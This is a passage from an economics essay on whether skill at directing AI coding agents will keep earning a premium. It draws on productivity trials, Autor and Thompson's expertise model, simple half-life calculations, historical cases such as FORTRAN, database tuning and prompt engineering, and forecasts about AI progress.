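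In an earlier trial at Google, 96 engineers were all given the same task, so they couldn't choose work that suited them. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI features made engineers about 21 percent faster, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. This may be because they were more skilled, or because they had had more practice with the company's tools.

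These tools are now out of date, and METR has tried to repeat its trial with newer ones. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

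The 14-point difference could easily be chance, given how wide the intervals are. It could also reflect experience, since the returning developers had had longer to learn, but the two groups differed in other ways. The ten returning developers had chosen to come back, and the new recruits worked on a more varied set of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

METR considers the results unreliable because so many people refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others didn't join at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably missed the people who benefit most from agents and the tasks where agents help them most. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to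 be larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) makes generous allowances for the missing people and tasks and arrives at a speed-up of about 20 percent, but presents this figure as an exploration of the bias, not a best guess.

This loss is a bigger problem for measuring differences in skill than for measuring the average speed-up. If some developers have become exceptionally good at directing agents, they have the most reason to avoid a trial that might randomly assign them to work without one. A trial without them will find little difference between users even if the difference is large.

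In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI, because measuring speed leaves out the jobs they would never have attempted without it. Choosing those jobs well may be one of the most useful skills in working with an agent, and a trial that sets the tasks in advance can't measure it. However, the survey relies on the kind of self-assessment that was very inaccurate in 2025.

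To measure learned skill properly, researchers would have to train a random half of a group to use an agent, give everyone the same realistic tasks, and have reviewers grade the work without knowing who was trained. Separate groups could get lessons in the tool, software design and the subject matter. None of these studies used this design, so they can show that some users do better than others, but not how much of the difference a course or a year's practice would produce.

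### Why needing a human is weak evidence

AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI is taking over some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved."

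A count of changes that involved a human doesn't show whether the work needed scarce skill, because a person can be indispensable to a job that almost anyone could do. A self-checkout till needs an attendant to confirm that a customer buying wine is an adult, but the shop can easily find someone to do it. Some of the steering at Google DeepMind may be just as simple, such as telling an agent to carry on or picking one of two options it has proposed. In other cases an engineer may have noticed a subtle flaw that only a few people in the world would have spotted, and the count doesn't distinguish these cases from the simple ones.

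Looking at who does the steering doesn't help tell these cases apart. Google DeepMind hires very selectively, so excellent engineers handle its changes whether or not the work requires their skill. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's users make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but this doesn't show that those decisions were difficult or that the agent would have chosen worse.

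People can also slow the work because their time is limited. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. Together the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent but the number of projects by only 50 percent, so some step between writing code and finishing software sped up much less. That step may depend partly on judgement that few people have and partly on reviewers who have too much to read. Hiring more ordinary reviewers would help only with the second problem.

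A company could test whether steering agents takes a rare skill by having newer staff steer a random share of the agents' work and checking, some months later, how often those changes had caused faults or needed rewriting. If the newcomers' changes held up as well as the veterans', the agents would need human attention but not a rare skill, and the fourth premise would still hold. If they held up much worse, the company would have evidence that the skill is scarce, which it can't get by counting how often humans are involved.

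## What happens to the value of expertise that keeps going out of date

Even if a company's veterans steer agents far better than its newcomers do, that advantage no longer justifies higher pay once a later release lets newcomers match them. Employers pay extra for a skill only while it is both useful and hard to find. Automation can change either condition, but it doesn't always lower pay for the work people still do.

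### Which part of the job the software takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American office jobs that lost much of their routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping, which left them with problems that take training to solve. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

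In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker has to do every task in the job that machines can't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify. If tasks are ranked by difficulty from 0 to 1 and machines can do everything up to 0.4, a job whose hardest task is 0.5 still needs some expertise, and one whose hardest task is 0.9 needs a lot. When machines reach 0.6, anyone can do the first job, and its pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. People in the second job get more done because machines now handle more of their simpler tasks, and nobody with expertise below 0.9 can compete with them. If machines later reach 0.9, anyone can do the second job too, and its pay also falls to the unskilled level.

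The pattern held across 303 occupations. Where automation had removed expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose relative to other jobs, and the reverse happened where it had removed simple tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because companies need only so much bookkeeping.

The same automation can therefore help one person who directs coding agents and hurt another. For a software engineer, knowing what to put in an instruction file is one of the simpler parts of the job. If the tool takes that over, the engineer has more time for design and review, which fewer people can do. For someone hired only to write prompts, that knowledge was the expert part of the job, and the remaining work is passing on what colleagues want. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that one technology can raise the barriers to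 elite occupations while opening others to more people. Engineers would end up in the inventory clerks' position if agents took over design and review as well.

People can be indispensable without earning a premium, like the attendant at a self-checkout till. Autor and Thompson mention that professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows why they spent the money. The repair shop manager likewise needs no training to answer the question about old customer records, so answering it won't raise the manager's pay, though working out how to delete personal data while keeping the invoices might.

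### How long a practice has to last

Time spent learning a practice is an investment, and a small calculation shows when it pays. Suppose a practice saves 2 hours a week at first, and the saving shrinks exponentially as new models stop making the mistake it prevents. With a half-life of h weeks, the saving in week t is 2 × 2^(−t/h) hours, and the total over all time is

2h / ln 2

With a half-life of six months (26 weeks), the practice saves about 75 hours in total, and with a half-life of three years (156 weeks), it saves about 450. If it takes 40 hours to learn, the net saving is 35 hours in the first case and 410 in the second.

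Now suppose the tool adopts the practice after T weeks. Everybody gets the saving from then on, so the person who learned it gains only the hours saved before that:

(2h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

The table shows the hours saved through learning, with the result after subtracting the 40 hours in brackets.

| When the tool adopts the practice | Half-life of six months | Half-life of three years |
|---|---|---|
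| Never | 75 (+35) | 450 (+410) |
| After nine months | 48 (+8) | 72 (+32) |
| After three months | 22 (−18) | 25 (−15) |

The 40 hours spent learning the practice take 21 weeks to recover with the long half-life and 29 with the short one. If the tool adopts the practice after three months, learning it was a waste of time with either half-life. Anthropic's "think" tool lasted about nine months, longer than either period, before the company recommended built-in reasoning instead. A programmer deciding whether to learn something therefore mostly needs to guess whether the vendor will build it in within about half a year. That is likely for a general trick and very unlikely for a rule about one company's billing service.

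The time it takes to learn a technique matters just as much. Hashimoto's rule is now so quick to learn that it saves that time back almost at once. But the table measures time saved, not pay, and nobody can charge more for knowing a rule that everyone knows.

### Whether learning quickly is the lasting skill

A common reply is that each practice may become obsolete, but people who learn the next one first will stay ahead. A personal blog post from May 2026, titled *Harness Engineering* like Böckeler's memo, makes a version of this argument. Its author expects tools and models to absorb most of today's harness work by about mid-2027, and calls the period until then a window of opportunity. The author thinks the ability to design will last, which means knowing when an agent needs an evaluator or which rule should become a tool. The post's only basis for the date is a guess at how much each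 release absorbs.

The calculation gives this reply some support. Suppose a practice has a six-month half-life, and a quick learner needs 10 hours to learn it while others need 40. If the tool doesn't adopt the practice, the quick learner nets 65 hours and the slow one 35. If the tool adopts it after three months, the quick learner still nets 12 hours, but the slow one does better to skip it. If a new practice of this kind came along every three months, the quick learner would come out 48 hours a year ahead, a little over one working week. So quick learners stay ahead, but early adoption cuts their lead on each practice from 30 hours to 12.

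Software now competes with people who learn new tools quickly. Anthropic's audit commands already do much of what a quick learner would do after a release, and Anthropic can ship its advice with the model. A person still has to judge whether the advice suits the project. That takes an understanding of software, and this understanding changes far more slowly than the tools do. It may be most of what people mean when they praise someone for picking up new tools fast.

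Evidence on fast-changing technical skills predates AI agents. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills in each occupation changed. They treat the value of experience as depending on how fast people learn on the job and how fast their old skills go out of date. Pay rises less with age in occupations that change faster, because more of what people know has become obsolete.

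In the earlier working paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) found that the extra pay from an applied science or technology degree, such as computer science or engineering, starts high and falls by more than half in the first ten years of work. Many graduates left these occupations over the same period. This counts against the reply, since people with computing degrees are presumably good at learning technical things, yet they still lost most of their pay advantage. Their pay didn't necessarily fall, because other graduates may have caught up. But even a quick learner in a fast-changing job has some of their knowledge go out of date every year, while nearly all of it would stay useful in a slow-changing job, and that may be one reason people leave.

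Losing half the value in ten years is also slow compared with a half-life of six months. Deming and Noray measured the value of whole degrees, which cover much more than current tools. Nobody has yet measured how quickly the pay premium for skill with coding agents shrinks.

### Compilers and assembly programming

In the early 1950s, programmers chose each machine instruction themselves and decided which values to keep in the processor's few registers. John Backus's team at IBM began work on FORTRAN in 1954 and delivered it to customers in April 1957. Programmers could write something close to a formula, and the compiler chose the instructions. Backus expected experts to reject FORTRAN unless its code ran almost as fast as theirs, so the team put much of its effort into optimisation. A year after delivery, a survey of 26 computer sites found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their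 problems.

Other kinds of programming took decades to follow. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie moved the Unix operating system from assembly to the C language in 1973. Chris Sawyer wrote most of the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon* in assembly in the late 1990s, and the developers of the video software FFmpeg still write its busiest loops in assembly.

Some assembly programmers moved on to writing compilers or larger programs in the new languages. Knowing how a processor uses memory still helped them find out why a program was slow, but tricks for one machine's instruction set became useless when that machine fell out of use. FORTRAN also let scientists write their own programs, as Autor and Thompson would predict when software takes over the expert part of a job. Programming still stayed well paid, probably because people wanted far more software once it was cheaper to write, and because programmers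 took on harder tasks.

Programmers who moved from writing instructions to designing programs were safe for more than sixty years because compilers couldn't design programs. Coding agents already do some of the design, so programmers who move up to higher-level work this time may have to move again after the next release. Another difference between agents and compilers favours people. A FORTRAN program states exactly what to calculate, and the compiler only has to preserve that meaning, whereas somebody has to decide much of what a request to "clean up the old customer accounts" means.

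### Query optimisers and database tuning

Programmers who wanted data from an early database had to spell out the route to it, including which index to open and which records to follow. In 1970, Edgar Codd at IBM proposed that they describe the data they want and leave the route to the software. In 1979, Patricia Selinger and her colleagues at IBM published what became the standard method for choosing the route. Their optimiser uses statistics about each table to estimate how much work different routes would take, and picks the one that takes the least. To list the customers in Lyon who ordered something in May, it could start from the customers or from the orders. If there are 200 customers in Lyon and two million orders in May, starting from the customers is far quicker.

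Companies were slow to trust this kind of optimiser. Oracle added one in 1992 and kept supporting its older, rule-based optimiser for about another decade. Meanwhile, database experts moved on to decisions that the new optimiser relied on but did not make, such as which indexes to create and how often to refresh the statistics. They also learned to override it with "hints" when it chose badly. Like old agent instructions, these hints could go out of date. A hint that had once sped up a slow query could later stop a better optimiser from finding a faster route.

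Software then began to automate the experts' new work too. In 1998, Microsoft released a tool that suggested indexes, and about twenty years later its cloud database could create them automatically and drop them if queries got slower. But in 2015, Viktor Leis and colleagues found that optimisers still routinely made large errors when estimating how many rows a step would produce. More than forty years after Selinger's paper, tuning is therefore still a job for specialists, though most programmers rarely need one.

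Database tuning is a closer parallel to harness engineering than the compiler is, because experts and software kept working on the same system and the experts' overrides kept going out of date. But an optimiser chooses only among ways of running a query that return the same rows, so its mistakes usually only slow the query down, whereas a coding agent can return the wrong program. That should make people slower to trust agents, but agents are also improving much faster. Each step in database tuning took a research team years, while one general model can improve at wording, planning and checking in the same release.

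Both cases also come from occupations that survived. Linotype operators, who set newspaper type in hot metal, had a hard-won skill too, but very little of it was worth anything once newspapers switched to computer typesetting in the 1970s.

### What became of the prompt engineer

New kinds of work often pay well at first. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes this to the new and scarce expertise such work requires, and reports that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held types of jobs introduced since 1970. Jobs that appeared and vanished within a few years hardly show up in that figure, and prompt engineering may be one of them.

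In 2023, newspapers said prompt engineers could earn $200,000 a year without coding. Fore (2025) reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed peaked that April (*This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*). Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, said prompting is a good skill to have, "but it's not an entire title." Microsoft asked 31,000 workers which new roles their companies were considering, and prompt engineer came second to last, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce's software.

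Prompt engineering was never a common job. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, found 72 prompt engineer positions among 20,662 LinkedIn postings, or about one in 290. Even these listed communication skills more often than prompt design (21.9 versus 18.7 percent).

Demand for the skill grew even as the job title became less common. Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Fields (2026) that many people do this work under other titles, such as AI agent engineer or data analyst. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, by Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, counts nearly 90,000 postings for work on AI agents, almost all in existing occupations. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that the share of postings mentioning agent-related skills rose from 0.06 percent in 2024 to 0.23 percent in 2025. CIO Dive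 reports that LinkedIn postings requiring AI literacy grew by more than 70 percent in a year.

This is what Autor and Thompson's model would predict. Prompting was all of the prompt engineer's expertise, so little of the job was left once models could follow plain requests and more people could write them. For data analysts, prompting was always a side task. But job advertisements can't show whether analysts who prompt well earn more than those who don't. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that people wouldn't be doing prompt engineering in five years. He was right about the job title well before the five years were up, but employers still ask for the skill.

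The makers of harnesses are hiring at high salaries. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents* offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year. The duties include finding the best ways to write skill files, but also fine-tuning models and building infrastructure, so the salary isn't for harness skill alone. They also include developing automated techniques for designing agents. Some of the best-paid people in the field are therefore paid partly to make its know-how unnecessary, and their salaries are consistent with the prediction that users' know-how will lose its value. Anthropic also advertised for a senior engineer on Claude Code in August 2026, and its *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Code* (2026) was still up on 30 November.

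*Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI vendors are placing large numbers of forward-deployed engineers inside customers' companies to show that AI is worth the investment. Vendors would have less reason to do this if the tools already set themselves up well. Geraldo (2026), of Thoughtworks, argues in *The harness is a product* that the harness has become the platform on which work with agents depends. Thoughtworks is a consultancy with an interest in that view, so the vendors' spending is better evidence about user harnesses. It shows that customers need help now, but it could be a temporary cost of introducing something new.

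### What workers, employers and tool makers should do

The prediction could turn out right, half right or wrong. In the table, "half right" means tools build in the tricks for directing agents, while engineering skill and subject knowledge stay scarce. "Wrong" means each new model brings new tricks that only practised users know.

| | Right | Half right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Expect no extra pay for directing agents | Learn tricks only when they are cheap, and spend long study on design, testing or a subject | Specialise in agents and relearn them with every release |
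| Employers | Hire from a much wider pool, at lower pay | Pair engineers with people who know the business | Keep a permanent team for the harness |
| Tool makers | Sell to people who can't program, and compete on price | Build in the general practices, and make agents ask about the rest | Sell expert help along with the tool |

If the prediction is right, more people will probably direct agents than do now. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled as their work got easier and their pay fell. The change would help workers who can't yet program and hurt those who have spent years learning to work with agents.

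Junior engineers used to learn by doing the simple tasks that agents now do. In the half-right case, experienced engineers become more valuable, as the accounting clerks did, but each company has less reason to train new ones and may hope to hire them from other companies. If every company does this, the shortage of experienced engineers gets worse, and employers may not notice the problem for years. A company that expects to need engineers in 2032 would have to pay juniors to do some work that an agent could do more cheaply.

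Vendors gain when their tools need no expertise, but competitors can copy a practice once it is in the product. Knowledge of a particular customer's business is harder to copy, which gives vendors another reason to send engineers to customers. Customers then risk having this knowledge stored in a form that only one vendor's tool can use.

Tests and written records of why the company made its decisions help in all three cases, because any agent or new employee can use them, so nobody has to decide today which column is correct. A 40-hour course in one tool's commands helps mainly in the third case.

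### If even judgement about aims stops being scarce

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the prediction could come true for nearly all expertise within about a year. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

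The first milestone would leave room for people who direct agents, because it compares AI alone with people who have no AI, and people working with AI might still beat either. The second would leave very little room. An AI that reached it could read a company's records, see that deleting accounts would also delete invoices, and predict which solution the owner would prefer. The owner would still have the right to choose, but would earn nothing extra for choosing well, because anyone could get equally good advice.

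The forecasters changed their minds mostly because of one report. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of that much speed-up by November was under 4 percent.

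The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates a lot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. By spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A company could have that preference and still need its engineers, so the milestone is weaker evidence about their value than it seems.

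Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's report is about automating AI research and contains no evidence on the step from there to beating experts at everything. That step may need data that is slow to collect from other fields. This objection matters most for the work of directing agents, because nobody has a test suite for an owner's aims.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-up. Anthropic's researchers said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, and Tadepalli's earlier calculation assumed 7 times. If the 7-times figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that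 this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but people also badly misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 trial.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change for a broader reason. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, rather than to a separate species. They wrote it in April 2025, before most of the progress that the new forecasts rely on. But electricity took decades to change how factories worked, even after the technology was ready.

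For someone deciding what to learn now, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Suppose all skill in directing agents becomes worthless at the end of 2027, about 56 weeks after early December 2026. A practice learned today that saves 2 hours a week at first would still save 58 hours with the six-month half-life and 99 with the three-year one. Both exceed the 40 hours it takes to learn, provided the tool's developers don't build the practice into it first. Under the same assumption, a two-year degree in directing agents started today would lose its value before the student graduated.
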